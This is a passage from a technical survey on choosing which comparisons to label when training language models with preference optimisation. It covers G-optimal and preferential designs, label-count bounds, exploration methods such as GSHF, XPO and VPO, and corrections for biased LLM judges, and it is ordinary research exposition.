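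Choosing the prompts and responses together achieves a largest centred variance of d in every case. Kim and colleagues show that V(π) is concave in the design, so any local maximum of its determinant is a global maximum. Moving a little weight onto response a of prompt x changes log det V(π) at a rate equal to that response's centred variance minus d. At the maximum, no such move can increase log det V(π), so no centred variance exceeds d. This is the Kiefer-Wolfowitz argument again, and the same condition gives a suitable centre for prompts that get no weight. A design over pairs, like the one in ODPO, also has a largest variance of d by the ordinary Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem. The d² therefore results from fixing the response distributions one prompt at a time.

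### Two rounds of DPO

Kim and colleagues use π^g in a two-round algorithm. Each round works as in on-policy DPO, except that the n comparisons come from an equal mixture of two distributions over prompts and responses. The first is π^g. In the second, prompts appear at their natural frequency and responses come from the current policy.

Read literally, this allows comparing a response from the current policy with one from the design. This does no harm because V is concave, so the mixture's covariance is at least the average of its two parts' covariances.

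The guarantee concerns the quantity

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V(π*) = √[(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ V(π*) (θ̂ − θ*)],

which is the typical error in the learned policy's log-probabilities over responses drawn from π*, ignoring a constant per prompt. Suppose γ is about 1/R, where R is again the largest distance allowed between π₀ and π*. For any ε up to about 1/d, the algorithm brings this error below ε with high probability if each round has about

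n ≈ dR²/ε²

labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither the coverage C nor the target's smallest feature variance appears in the formula. The earlier guarantee for on-policy DPO needed the target's responses to vary in every direction, because it measured the plain distance between θ̂ and θ*. Here, errors in directions where π* hardly varies count for little.

The proof first bounds the prediction error after fitting a batch of n labels. Over comparisons from the same distribution as the batch, the mean squared error in the predicted preference probabilities is at most (4d/n)·ln(9γRn/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 100 features, a million labels, γR = 1 and δ = 0.05, the root-mean-square error is at most 9 percentage points. As in the analysis of on-policy DPO, this bounds the error in the weights, measured with the covariance of the distribution that supplied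 the batch. The mixture's covariance is at least half of V(π^g) and at least half of the current policy's covariance, so after each round the error measured with either covariance is at most about ε, provided that n ≈ dR²/ε².

In round one, the current policy is π₀, and its half of the batch may be nearly useless. The design half is enough to control the error at every response. Write Δ = θ* − θ̂₁. The rescaling constants of the two policies combine to give

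ln [π*(a|x)/π̂₁(a|x)] = Δᵀψ(x,a) + ln E[exp(−Δᵀψ(x,a′))],

where the average is over responses a′ drawn from π*. Neither term can exceed the largest value of |Δᵀψ| for that prompt. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, |Δᵀψ| is at most the error measured with V(π^g), which is ε, times the square root of the largest prediction variance, which is d. So

ln [π*(a|x)/π̂₁(a|x)] ≤ 2dε

for every prompt and response. If ε is at most 1/d, no response is more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under π* as under π̂₁. The density ratio bounds coverage, so the coverage of π* by the new policy is also at most 7.4.

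Round two draws half of its comparisons from π̂₁. The error measured with V(π̂₁) is at most about ε, and measuring it with V(π*) instead multiplies it by at most √7.4 ≈ 2.7, which completes the proof.

The argument doesn't use the π₀ half of round one or the design half of round two. A developer could therefore take round one entirely from the design and round two entirely from the updated policy, and get the same guarantee with half the labels. The unused halves might still be worth labeling. The π₀ half supplies ordinary text from the model in case the features are poor, and the design half keeps checking responses that π̂₁ seldom produces.

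### The size of the first batch

If ε is larger than about 1/d after round one, the bound on the log-ratio is too weak to give good coverage. The first batch therefore needs about dR²·d² = d³R² labels, even if the developer wants only a rough answer.

On-policy DPO without a design also needs a minimum batch. When the formula includes the number of features, the guarantee requires about d²C labels per round, even for the most favourable target. The preferential design therefore lowers the minimum only when C exceeds dR². A design whose largest variance is d would need ε to be at most 1/√d, which would reduce the minimum to d²R².

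The table uses 100 features, takes coverage at its theoretical ceiling of e^(2R), and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Distance R | Coverage | On-policy DPO, d²C | Preferential design, d³R² | Design with largest variance d, d²R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 150 | 1.5 million | 6 million | 60,000 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 220 million | 25 million | 250,000 |
| 10 | 490 million | 4.9 trillion | 100 million | 1 million |

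Coverage can grow exponentially with R, while the bound on the number of labels the design needs grows only as R², so the design has a much smaller bound when π* is far from π₀. When the two are close, plain on-policy sampling has the smaller bound. Taken literally, almost all of these numbers exceed any human labelling budget, but the comparison between columns is more informative. Using d² rather than d changes that comparison a great deal.

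### Labelling a single batch

Could the developer skip the second round and train once on comparisons from the design? Kim and colleagues do not state a guarantee for this, but one follows from their inequalities. For any weights u, the variance of uᵀφ under π* is at most the average of (uᵀψ)² under π*, which in turn is at most its largest value. Proposition 4.2, the d² bound proved above, limits that largest value to d²·uᵀV(π^g)u. Therefore

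V(π*) ≤ d²·V(π^g).

The design's coverage is at most d² for every policy, since the argument uses nothing specific to π*. One batch of n labels gives an error of about √(dR²/n) when measured with V(π^g), and up to d times that when measured with V(π*). An error of ε therefore takes about d³R²/ε² labels, which is d² times as many as one round of the two-round algorithm. With 20 features, R = 5 and ε = 0.05, the two rounds need 400,000 labels in total and the single batch needs 80 million. However, the single batch's guarantee holds for every ε, without the condition that the two-round algorithm requires.

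The factor of d² is probably pessimistic, because it comes from assuming that the whole estimation error lies in the direction where the design is weakest compared with π*. Han and colleagues study this setting, with one batch of pairs chosen before any labels arrive, and bound the policy's shortfall from the best value of the regularised objective. Once n is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times a trace divided by n. For independent draws from π, that trace is proportional to tr(V(π*)V(π)⁻¹), which averages over the target's responses instead of taking the worst one. This quantity equals d when the responses come from π* itself and is at most d² for the preferential design, so the penalty for using a single batch drops from d² to d. For a design with a largest variance of d, the quantity is also at most d, and the penalty disappears. These results hold only for large n,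 and the theorem doesn't specify the constant or how large n must be.

Guarding against the worst case has a similar drawback in contextual bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks an action after seeing a context. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses a G-optimal design because its privacy constraints rule out the "distributional" optimal design used in earlier work. This substitution multiplies the main term of its regret bound by √d.

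### What the developer still needs

Of the two-round algorithm's 2n comparisons, n come from the design and n/2 from π₀, so the developer can collect three quarters of the labels before training. The other n/2 can't be collected until π̂₁ is available, so human labelling would need two sessions, compared with four to seven for on-policy DPO in the earlier examples.

The label count still depends partly on how far π* is from π₀, because it includes R². Rewards also have to stay within a limited range, because the design does not change the factor of e^(4γR) in the full formula, which grows from about 55 when γR = 1 to about 163,000 when γR = 3.

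The theorem also assumes that reward is linear in known features, that some policy in the family equals π*, and that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. If no policy in the family equals π*, Kim and colleagues say their results hold with an added error term. If the judge is biased, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead of people's. The linear assumption matters more here than in on-policy training, because the design may include responses that no sensible policy would produce. Labels on those responses help only if their reward depends on the features in the same way as the reward of ordinary text.

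### Why the lower bounds do not apply

The lower bound of √(C/n) for offline learners applies to those whose comparisons come from π₀, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee, even though most of the algorithm's data is fixed in advance. When the comparisons come from the preferential design, the design's own coverage, which is at most d², replaces C.

In the earlier example with ten responses, only about 20 of a million comparisons sampled from π₀ pair the rare response with a different one. The design gives each response a probability of 1/10, regardless of its probability under π₀, and this raises the number to about 180,000.

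The design removes the dependence on coverage because it can show the judge any response, even one π₀ would never write. The developer must therefore already have a list of the possible responses and their features. The framework of Foster and colleagues has no such list, so a learner may have to draw about C responses before it finds the good one. The two results are consistent because Kim and colleagues count only labels and take the list as given.

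A language model has too many possible responses to list in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. A developer would have to compute the design over a smaller pool of responses, and its guarantee would apply only to policies restricted to that pool. If the pool consists of 1,000 samples per prompt from π₀, it has a 1% chance of containing a response that π₀ produces once in 100,000 draws. The dependence on coverage therefore returns in the number of responses the developer has to generate. Adding responses written by people or by other models would help if those sources cover π* better than π₀ does.

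### Exploration during training

Several earlier algorithms also have label guarantees that don't depend on π₀'s coverage. They decide what to explore during training, using the labels collected so far.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduces a method called GSHF, short for Gibbs sampling from human feedback. Each round uses two policies. The main policy is the best guess from all labels so far. The second, called the enhancer, differs from the main policy as much as possible in directions where the reward is still uncertain, subject to a limit on the divergence between the two. The judge then compares one response from each. With d features and a shortfall of s, the guarantee requires about d ln d rounds of about d/s² labels each, or about d²/s² labels in total, ignoring the logarithmic factor. The number of rounds depends on d because exploring an uncertain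 direction makes it less uncertain, and this can happen only about d ln d times before little uncertainty is left.

For 100 features, the formula gives about 650 rounds. According to the same paper, developers who collect human labels between rounds have typically run about one round a week. At that pace, 650 rounds would take more than 12 years. The developer also has to compute a new enhancer every round. For a neural network, the uncertainty has no closed form, so the paper discusses substitutes, such as using an earlier checkpoint of the model as the enhancer or picking the best of several samples.

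XPO, the method of Xie and colleagues that adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss, collects one comparison per round, between a response from the current policy and one from π₀, and then refits the policy to all the labels. The number of labels it needs depends on coverability, which is the best coverage that any single distribution could provide for all the policies in the family. XPO only requires such a distribution to exist, while Kim and colleagues' preferential design constructs one, though the design measures coverage by feature variance and XPO's analysis uses density ratios. Unlike the design, XPO also works for nonlinear policy families. XPO's drawback is the training problem noted earlier, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The DPO loss in Kim and colleagues' algorithm is convex for linear softmax policies, so standard methods can minimise it.

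*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach. When several reward functions fit the labels about equally well, VPO favours the one whose best policy would achieve the highest value. This is a standard way to encourage exploration, because the policy is good if the optimistic guess is right, and otherwise the next labels reveal the mistake. Comparisons cannot identify a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, and such a constant would let the value grow without limit. VPO therefore requires the reward to average zero under a fixed reference distribution over responses. The optimistic term then simplifies to a penalty on the log-probabilities that the new policy gives to responses from that distribution, so VPO can still train the policy directly, as DPO does. In each round, it draws one new prompt and samples two responses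 to it from the current policy.

Cen and colleagues prove their guarantee for linear rewards. Xie and colleagues point out that the number of labels needed in the first version of this guarantee depends exponentially on the KL regularisation parameter.

In the table, ε is the error in log-probabilities from Kim and colleagues' theorem, and s is the shortfall in the regularised objective.

| Method | Rounds | Labels, up to constants and logarithms | What changes during training |
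|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential design | 2 | dR²/ε² per round, and at least d³R² | The policy, once between batches |
| GSHF | About d ln d | d²/s² in total | The policy and the enhancer, every round |
| XPO | One per label | Coverability × log of the number of policies / s² | The policy, after every label |
| VPO | One per label | Of order 1/s² | The policy, after every label |

The shortfall s equals γ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the learned policy and π*. For small errors that divergence is about ε²/2, so s is about γε²/2. The preferential design's label count then grows as 1/s, while the label counts guaranteed for the exploration methods grow as 1/s². The design therefore compares best with those methods when the developer wants high accuracy.

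For example, with 100 features, R = 5 and γ = 0.2, GSHF needs 650 rounds of 10,000 labels, or 6.5 million in total, to reach a shortfall of 0.1. With the same values, the preferential design needs at least 25 million labels in each of its two rounds, but its shortfall is then about 0.00001. GSHF would need 10¹² labels per round to match that. With a design whose largest variance is d, two rounds of 250,000 labels each would bring the shortfall to about 0.001, using 500,000 labels in total compared with GSHF's 6.5 million for a shortfall of 0.1.

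## Is the largest prediction variance the right thing to minimise?

The largest prediction variance depends only on the feature vectors and each comparison's share of the labels, so it does not reflect how clear a preference already is, how much an error would change the trained policy, or whether the judge shares people's preferences. Several recent papers therefore propose other criteria.

### Preferences that are already clear

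Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, turned the G criterion into an adaptive rule, APO. After each label, APO refits the reward weights and computes the uncertainty of every available comparison,

zᵀH⁻¹z, where H = λI + Σ p(1−p) zzᵀ.

The sum runs over the comparisons labelled so far, p is the fitted preference probability, and λI is a small multiple of the identity matrix that makes H invertible. The next label goes to the comparison with the largest value. This resembles a Frank-Wolfe step taken one label at a time.

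Das and colleagues prove that after n labels the reward lost on the worst prompt is at most of order d/√(κn), ignoring logarithms and the length of the weight vector, where κ is again the smallest possible value of p(1−p). Reward gaps of up to 4 therefore raise the bound by a factor of about 7.5. The bound depends on d and n in the same way as the one for ODPO, which fixes its design in advance, so it shows no worst-case benefit from seeing labels during collection.

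They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. Their example has N prompts with two responses each. The difference vector is (1, 0) for all but one prompt, and (−½, √3/2) for the last. The first response always has the higher reward, by ln(N − 1). If the number of labels, n, is far below N, a random sample will probably miss the last prompt, and the first response will probably win every comparison. The best-fitting weights then favour the wrong response to the last prompt. With 2,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 90% of the time and loses 7.6 in reward on that prompt, but only 0.004 when averaged over all 2,000. The example is therefore a strong argument against random sampling only for a developer who cares about every prompt rather than the average.

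In the first experiment, a sentiment classifier acted as the judge of film reviews written by GPT-2. A reward model trained on 250 comparisons chosen by APO predicted held-out preferences better than one trained on 2,000 random comparisons. A policy trained with 500 comparisons chosen by APO beat one trained with 2,000 random comparisons 60% of the time. The second experiment used Anthropic's preference data and the model gemma-2b, and APO again won 60% of the time, with both methods using 2,000 comparisons. Das and colleagues had weighted this pool towards close comparisons to make careful selection matter more. About 56% of its pairs had a reward gap below 1, compared with 43% in the data it was drawn from.

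These experiments used a simplified APO that leaves out the factor p(1−p) and works in batches. With fixed features, its choices do not depend on the labels, so a developer could have listed every comparison in advance. The results are therefore good evidence for choosing comparisons by variance instead of at random, but provide no evidence about adapting those choices to the labels.

Zhao and Jun argue that APO uses the wrong criterion to choose which pairs to label. If the estimated reward gap is 2 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.4 for another, APO would label the first pair again because its interval is wider. But only the second preference is still in doubt, because its interval includes zero.

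Their criterion follows from asking how many labels it takes to get a sign right. After n labels, the error in the estimated gap wᵀz is about √(zᵀM_w⁻¹z/n), where M_w is the information matrix with the factors p(1−p). The sign is reliable once this error is well below |wᵀz|, which requires n to be a multiple of zᵀM_w⁻¹z/(wᵀz)². The best design for getting every sign right makes the largest of these ratios as small as possible:

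ρ* = min over designs of max over z of zᵀM_w⁻¹z/(wᵀz)².

The G criterion includes only the numerator. An example shows the effect of leaving out the denominator. Suppose there are d comparisons with orthogonal difference vectors, so that a label on one gives no evidence about the others. One comparison has a small reward gap ε, and the rest have gaps of 1. The comparison with gap ε needs about 1/ε² labels. A rule that equalises the variances labels every comparison about equally often, so it needs about d/ε² labels in total. A rule that stops labelling a comparison once its sign is clear needs about d + 1/ε². Zhao and Jun prove the first rate for APO's rule and the second for a greedy rule of their own, both up to logarithmic factors.

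The table shows how many labels are needed for a 95% chance of getting the signs of all 100 comparisons right. The first two counts are calculated from the two designs using a normal approximation. The last column gives a lower bound that Zhao and Jun prove for any method with that guarantee.

| Gap ε of the close comparison | Equal variances | Variance divided by squared gap | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
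| 0.2 | 34,000 | 6,500 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 137,000 | 9,800 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 13.7 million | 437,000 | 135,000 |

The proof of the lower bound takes the comparison with the largest ratio and changes the weights just enough to reverse its preference, in the direction that changes the other label probabilities least. Any method that fails with probability at most δ needs enough labels to distinguish the changed weights from the true ones, which means at least 8κρ* ln(1/(2.4δ)) labels in expectation. The main term in the guarantee for the paper's own algorithm is also proportional to ρ*, so that term is within a factor of about 1/(8κ) of the best possible, apart from constants and logarithms. This factor is 1.2 when no reward gap exceeds 2, 7 when none exceeds 4, and about 2,750 for gaps of up to 10.

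### The price of learning the gaps

The obvious difficulty is that nobody knows the reward gaps before collecting labels. Zhao and Jun deal with this by starting from the very design they criticise. Their algorithm has three stages:

1. Label a first batch according to a G-optimal design, and estimate the weights.
2. In each round, compute a design for the comparisons whose signs are still unclear, collect labels, and drop every comparison whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold. Then halve the threshold and repeat.
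3. When no comparisons are left, label everything from stage 2 a second time and fit the final weights to the new labels.

The last stage is necessary because their error bound does not hold for data that earlier answers helped to select. It doubles the number of labels needed for the main phase. The first batch is a bigger problem, at least in theory. Its size grows roughly as d², and for the 100 orthogonal comparisons the published formula gives about 240 million labels, far more than the gap-based design could save. Zhao and Jun use 5d labels instead in their simulation.

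The greedy rule is simpler. It always labels the comparison with the largest value of

confidence width − |estimated gap|.

With no data, every estimated gap is zero, and this rule is the same as the largest-variance rule. As labels come in, it excludes comparisons with clear answers. A developer who sends everything to the annotators in one batch has no labels when choosing comparisons, so the two rules select the same ones.

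Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's preference data, with fixed text embeddings, batches of 50 labels and 50 repeated runs. It predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five rival methods. D-optimal selection did well early and then levelled off, while picking the comparisons with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the fitted reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. When two judge models scored these choices, the greedy rule came out ahead of every rival with both judges at all three label budgets. Its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

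In a simulation with 100 comparisons and 15 features, a practical form of the three-stage algorithm established more signs than its rivals with both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. But the simulation suits the method well, because the 40 hard comparisons have difference vectors only 0.15 long. Their prediction variances are therefore small, and a variance-based rule tends not to choose them. The rule based only on the estimated gap did much worse than the rest because it kept labelling the hard comparisons, which nearly all point the same way, and left the other directions uncertain.

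Whether this matters for alignment depends on the goal. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and they leave open how that affects the policy trained on it. Getting the sign of a 0.01 gap wrong lowers the reward by at most 0.01. If γ = 0.1, the true gap multiplies the odds of the better response by 1.1 and a fitted gap of −0.01 multiplies them by 0.9, which users would hardly notice. Estimating a gap of 1 as 1.5 gets the sign right but multiplies the odds by an extra factor of about 150. The target policy π* depends on the sizes of the gaps, so a correct ranking is not enough to recover it.

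### Errors that change the policy

Han and colleagues start from the trained policy and work back to the design. For a small error Δ in the policy weights, the policy's shortfall in the regularised objective is about

(γ/2) ΔᵀV(π*)Δ.

If preferences are close to even, n labels from a design over pairs give Δ a covariance of about 4M⁻¹/(γ²n). The expected shortfall is then roughly

(2/(γn)) · tr(V(π*)M⁻¹).

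The trace is the average prediction variance over responses drawn from π*, each measured relative to the average response to its prompt. So Han and colleagues minimise an average, whereas the G criterion minimises a maximum. Statisticians have long called such average-minimising designs I-optimal.

Their upper bound on DPO's shortfall is a constant times this trace divided by n. They also prove that no estimation method can achieve a shortfall below another constant times the same expression, when both the shortfall and the expression are averaged over a smooth range of possible targets. The trace therefore captures, up to those constants, how the choice of comparisons affects the final policy. For nonlinear policies, the constant in the upper bound also contains the number of dimensions, which widens the gap between the two bounds.

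Minimising the average prediction variance can favour a different design from minimising the maximum, even in Smith's quadratic. The A-optimal design has a lower average variance than the G-optimal one (2.13 versus 2.4) but a higher maximum (4 versus 3).

The difference can be much larger for preferences. Suppose there are 100 equally common prompts, each with two responses and, again, its own feature. The reward gap is 1 for 99 of the prompts and small for the other. The table shows the share of labels that this close comparison gets under each criterion when γ = 0.1 and the developer knows the true rewards. In the last row, the worse response to each of the 99 clear prompts is 22,000 times as likely as the better one under π₀, so the two are equally likely under π*.

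| Criterion | Share if the small gap is 0.1 | Share if the small gap is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest variance | 1% | 1% |
| Getting every sign right | 44% | 99.99% |
| Policy shortfall, π₀ even on every prompt | 40% | 43% |
| Policy shortfall, π₀ against the better response on clear prompts | 0.9% | 1% |

If π₀ gives both responses equal probability on every prompt, the trace criterion supports much of what Zhao and Jun say. A reward gap of 1 already makes the better response almost certain under π*, so measuring that gap more precisely changes little, and the close comparison should get far more than an equal share of the budget. But its share levels off at 43%, while the criterion for signs puts almost the whole budget on a gap of 0.001. If π₀ strongly favours the worse response, π* is evenly balanced on the prompts with clear gaps too, so those gaps matter as much as the close one and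 the G criterion is almost exactly right. Kim and colleagues built their design for this case, in which coverage is poor.

### The target in the trace

The trace contains V(π*), which is unknown because π* is the policy the developer is trying to learn. Han and colleagues replace it with V(π₀) because the penalty keeps the two policies close. They prove that this substitution worsens the result by at most a constant factor that depends on the distance between the policies.

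The proof's bound on that factor is too large to be useful. It depends on the smallest probability that any policy in the family gives to any response. With ten candidate responses and scores between −5 and 5, the lower bound on that probability is about 4.5 in a million. The constant contains one over the square of this bound, which is about 5 × 10¹⁰ in the most favourable case, and the guarantee for the chosen design squares that figure again.

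A small example gives a better idea of how many labels each design actually needs. Suppose two prompts are equally common and have two responses each. The starting model, π₀, is equally likely to give either response to the first prompt, but gives one of the responses to the second only once in 40,000 draws. The target is equally likely to give either response to both prompts, so the coverage of π₀ is about 10,000. The best design and the G-optimal design both split the labels equally between the prompts. The design based on V(π₀) gives the second prompt 1% of the labels, and needs about 25 times as many labels as the equal split for the same shortfall. Drawing both responses from π₀ would need about 10,000 times as many as the equal split.

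The share of labels depends on the square root of the feature variance, so in this kind of example the plug-in design incurs a factor of about √C/4, where ordinary sampling incurs C. This is a large improvement on the usual pipeline, but it still depends on coverage. Kim and colleagues' design removes that dependence because it does not use π₀ to decide which directions matter.

The G criterion also protects against a change in the mix of prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is medical, that medical and other prompts each have one feature of their own, and that the target's responses vary equally on both kinds. A G-optimal design splits the labels evenly, and both kinds have a variance of 2. The design with the lowest average variance gives medical prompts 1% of the labels. This reduces the average to 1.02 but raises the variance for medical prompts to about 101. If half of the users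 then ask medical questions, the average becomes 51, compared with 2 for the G-optimal design.

A G-optimal design over pairs keeps the trace at or below d/2 for any target policy and any mix of prompts from the pool. With 100 features, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 labels, the shortfall is then at most 0.1 by the approximate formula. The guarantee covers only prompts in the pool and prompts whose difference vectors have no larger variance than those in the pool. A developer who knows the future prompts well can do better by minimising the average variance over them, but the developer of a general assistant seldom knows them that well.

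### Results for the trace criterion

Han and colleagues first ran simulations in which the reward model was exactly right. The plug-in design did nearly as well as a design that used the true target. Both beat uniform sampling, most clearly with few labels, and sampling pairs according to π₀ did badly. The simpler simulation was an easy test for the plug-in because all rewards were close together, and small rewards help keep π* near π₀.

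Their film review experiment used GPT-2-large and the small prompt and response pools described earlier. They took the design's features from the model's last hidden layer and estimated V(π₀) from the model's log-probabilities. They then trained policies with seven values of γ between 0.05 and 5 and compared each policy's reward with its divergence from π₀. The designed datasets gave a better trade-off between the two for both prompt selection (30 runs) and response selection (80 runs).

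The larger experiment used Pythia-2.8B and 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's data, with the features reduced to 128 dimensions. The design selected 80,400 or 96,480 comparisons, and the baseline took the same number from the top of the list. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The designed selection had the higher win rate at both sizes and all three sampling temperatures. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points. At these sizes, the designed and baseline datasets would also share about half of their comparisons, which makes a big difference in results unlikely.

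These experiments show that the trace criterion beats arbitrary selection, as Das and colleagues had shown for variance. None of them included a G- or D-optimal design, so they cannot settle whether minimising the average is better than minimising the maximum. The closest to a direct test is a study of biased judges, where a policy-weighted trace criterion that did not account for the bias did slightly worse than D-optimal design.

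### Biased judges

All the criteria so far assume that labels are noisy but correct on average. This assumption usually fails when a language model provides the labels, and minimising the variance does not remove the resulting bias.

One might hope to fix the judge first, by calibrating it on comparisons that people have also labelled. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show why this can fail when a design chooses the comparisons. Let δ(z) be the judge's preference probability minus people's. What distorts the fitted reward is the average of δ(z)z over the labelled comparisons. If ν is the mix of comparisons used for calibration, and ω(z) is how many times as often the design picks z, then

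average of δz under the design = E_ν[δ(z)z] + E_ν[(ω(z) − 1)δ(z)z].

Even if the first term is zero, the second usually is not. Errors that cancelled out in the calibration data no longer cancel when a design picks some comparisons more often than others.

Suppose that a judge prefers the longer of two answers 60% of the time for both recipe and legal questions, while people prefer it 50% of the time for recipes and 70% for legal questions. On a calibration set with equal numbers of each, the judge looks perfect because its overall rate matches people's. If a design then chooses recipe questions for 90% of the comparisons, people would prefer the longer answer in 52% of them, but the judge would still prefer it in 60%. A reward model with one weight for length would give the longer answer 0.41 more reward if trained on the judge's labels, but only 0.08 more if trained on people's. With γ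 = 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of a longer answer by 26, and buying more labels doesn't reduce it.

Designs that minimise variance may be especially exposed to this problem because they favour extreme contrasts. Language-model judges have known biases related to style and answer order. When such a judge compares a very long answer with a very short one, the result may mostly reflect the judge's bias about length, even though the comparison looks informative about people's preferences.

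### Designing around the bias

Du and colleagues add the bias to the statistical model. The log-odds of a human label are wᵀz, as before, and those of a judge's label are wᵀz + bᵀu, where u is a vector of features that describe when the judge deviates from people and b is an unknown set of weights. A small sample of human labels helps to separate w from b. The information about people's preferences is then

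M_ww − M_wb M_bb⁻¹ M_bw.

The first term is the information the labels would provide if the bias were known. The second is the information the developer loses by estimating the bias from the same labels, and it grows with the overlap between the reward and bias features.

At one extreme, the judge is biased towards longer answers and every comparison differs only in length. The bias is then indistinguishable from the true effect of length, so the subtraction removes all the information from the judge's labels and leaves only that from the human labels. At the other extreme, the judge favours whichever answer comes first. If the design puts the longer answer first half of the time, the effects of length and position cancel in M_wb when preferences are close to even, and the subtraction removes almost nothing.

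Their method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), minimises the same kind of policy-weighted trace that Han and colleagues use, but with this reduced information matrix. It solves the problem with Frank-Wolfe steps, then rounds the result to a set of distinct comparisons. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound on the worst-case policy error of any estimator and construct an estimator that reaches it to leading order. These results hold for a fixed design and known bias features, when the true weights are close to an assumed value.

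In practice, the developer has to learn the bias features from m earlier comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. This adds a second error to the policy, so the total is about Φ/n + K/m, where Φ and K depend on the design. In one simulation, Φ was 1.02 and K was 0.26, so the two errors were about the same size when m was a quarter of n. A design with a lower Φ can have a higher K. With 960 judge labels and 960 human labels, NAOD did worse than the uncorrected design when there was little earlier data. The two designs performed about equally with 960 earlier comparisons, and NAOD did better with 1,920.

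Du and colleagues then tested NAOD on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, with 17 language models as judges. Each run used 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and they repeated every combination on 15 random splits of the data. Policy regret is the shortfall relative to a reward model fitted to separate human labels.

| How the judge's comparisons were chosen | Policy regret, in thousandths | Human preferences predicted correctly |
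|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain label | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Policy-weighted, bias ignored in the design | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD had 29% less regret than the matching design without the correction and 19% less than the D-optimal design. It beat the D-optimal design on 12 of the 15 splits. Its advantage over the uncorrected design shrank as the number of judge labels grew.

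In the same test, always choosing the comparison with the most uncertain label, which is the closest one, did much worse than choosing at random. This agrees with Zhao and Jun's simulation, in which small gaps alone were a poor guide. D-optimal design, which has the same solution as G-optimal design in the classical setting, had half the regret of random selection. Much of the benefit therefore came from spreading the labels across the feature space, and the correction for bias added a smaller gain.

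The regret figures are less impressive given that NAOD predicted human preferences only 0.05 percentage points more often than random selection did (last column). Regret is also a proxy, because it is calculated as if a fitted reward model were the truth. The reward in these tests had only two features. With hundreds of features, more directions could be confused with the judge's bias, and telling them apart would probably require more human labels.

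Du and colleagues learned the bias features from 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels, about 17 times the largest human budget in the test, and did not count these in the budgets. At the $1.30 to $1.55 per label estimated earlier for crowdworkers, a developer without existing labelled comparisons would pay $11,000 to $13,000 before choosing the first comparison.

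## What happens with real language models?

The guarantee for the preferential G-optimal design assumes a complete list of responses, features that do not change, and enough labels to estimate a weight for every feature. None of these conditions holds for a language model, so researchers have to simplify the design. Most experiments test a D-optimal or related rule instead, and nearly all use an AI judge in place of people.

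### From the theorem to a candidate pool

Kim and colleagues leave open whether one can avoid solving a separate design for every prompt. This is possible when each prompt has a small pool of sampled responses instead of a full list, because no design can beat uniform sampling within a prompt that has a dozen responses and 4,096 features. Dividing the labels among prompts is still necessary but takes little compute. A design over k candidates with d features takes roughly kd² operations, which is about 2 × 10¹³ for 100,000 prompts with 12 responses each. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about that many operations to write two or three answers of 500 tokens.

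The drawback of the pool is that coverage matters again. Even a pool of 128 samples per prompt, which is large compared with those in the experiments below, has only a 12% chance of including a kind of response that π₀ produces once in 1,000 draws.

The number of labels is a bigger obstacle. The size of the first batch scales with d³, which is about 7 × 10¹⁰ for 4,096 features, before multiplying by R² and the constants. At one cent per AI-judged pair, that many labels would cost $700 million. With a dozen responses per prompt, the tighter bound on the prediction variance reduces the first batch to about 11d², or 185 million labels, which is still far too many for human judges.

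The theorem explains why a first batch that includes rare responses makes the second batch more informative, but it doesn't give a practical batch size.

Another problem is that training can change the features after the design is fixed. Two responses that looked alike at the start may come to differ, and the design may have skipped comparing them. Researchers get around this by recomputing the features every few labels, but then the design is no longer fixed before training.

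### Features and dimensions

The usual shortcut is to treat only the last layer of a network as trainable. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, train a small reward network on text embeddings and use its last hidden layer as the features. They retrain the whole network after each batch of labels, which also updates the features. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* takes its features from the last hidden layer of the language model itself.

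*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients as feature vectors. DPO gives each response the score γ ln(π/π₀), and the gradient of that score lists how much it would change if each parameter moved slightly. The gradient can serve as a feature vector because the score is nearly linear in it for small parameter changes. To keep the vectors manageable, *ActiveDPO* computes gradients only for LoRA weights, a small set of added parameters that developers train in place of the full model. These amount to 1% to 2% of the model's size, or 70 to 140 million numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model. A random projection then reduces the gradient to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between vectors. In the paper's tests, fewer dimensions gave worse results and more gave no further gain.

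Even so, most of these experiments have very few labels relative to the number of features, d. For comparison, the guarantee for ODPO, the pair design of Scheid and colleagues, requires at least d² labels.

| Experiment | Features, d | d² | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 2 | 4 | 256 to 1,024 from AI judges |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, Nectar | 100 | 10,000 | A few hundred rankings |
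| Han and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | 128 | 16,384 | 80,400 or 96,480 |
| *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* | 4,096 | 17 million | About 2,000 to 4,000 |
| Lin and colleagues | 8,192 | 67 million | 50 per round |

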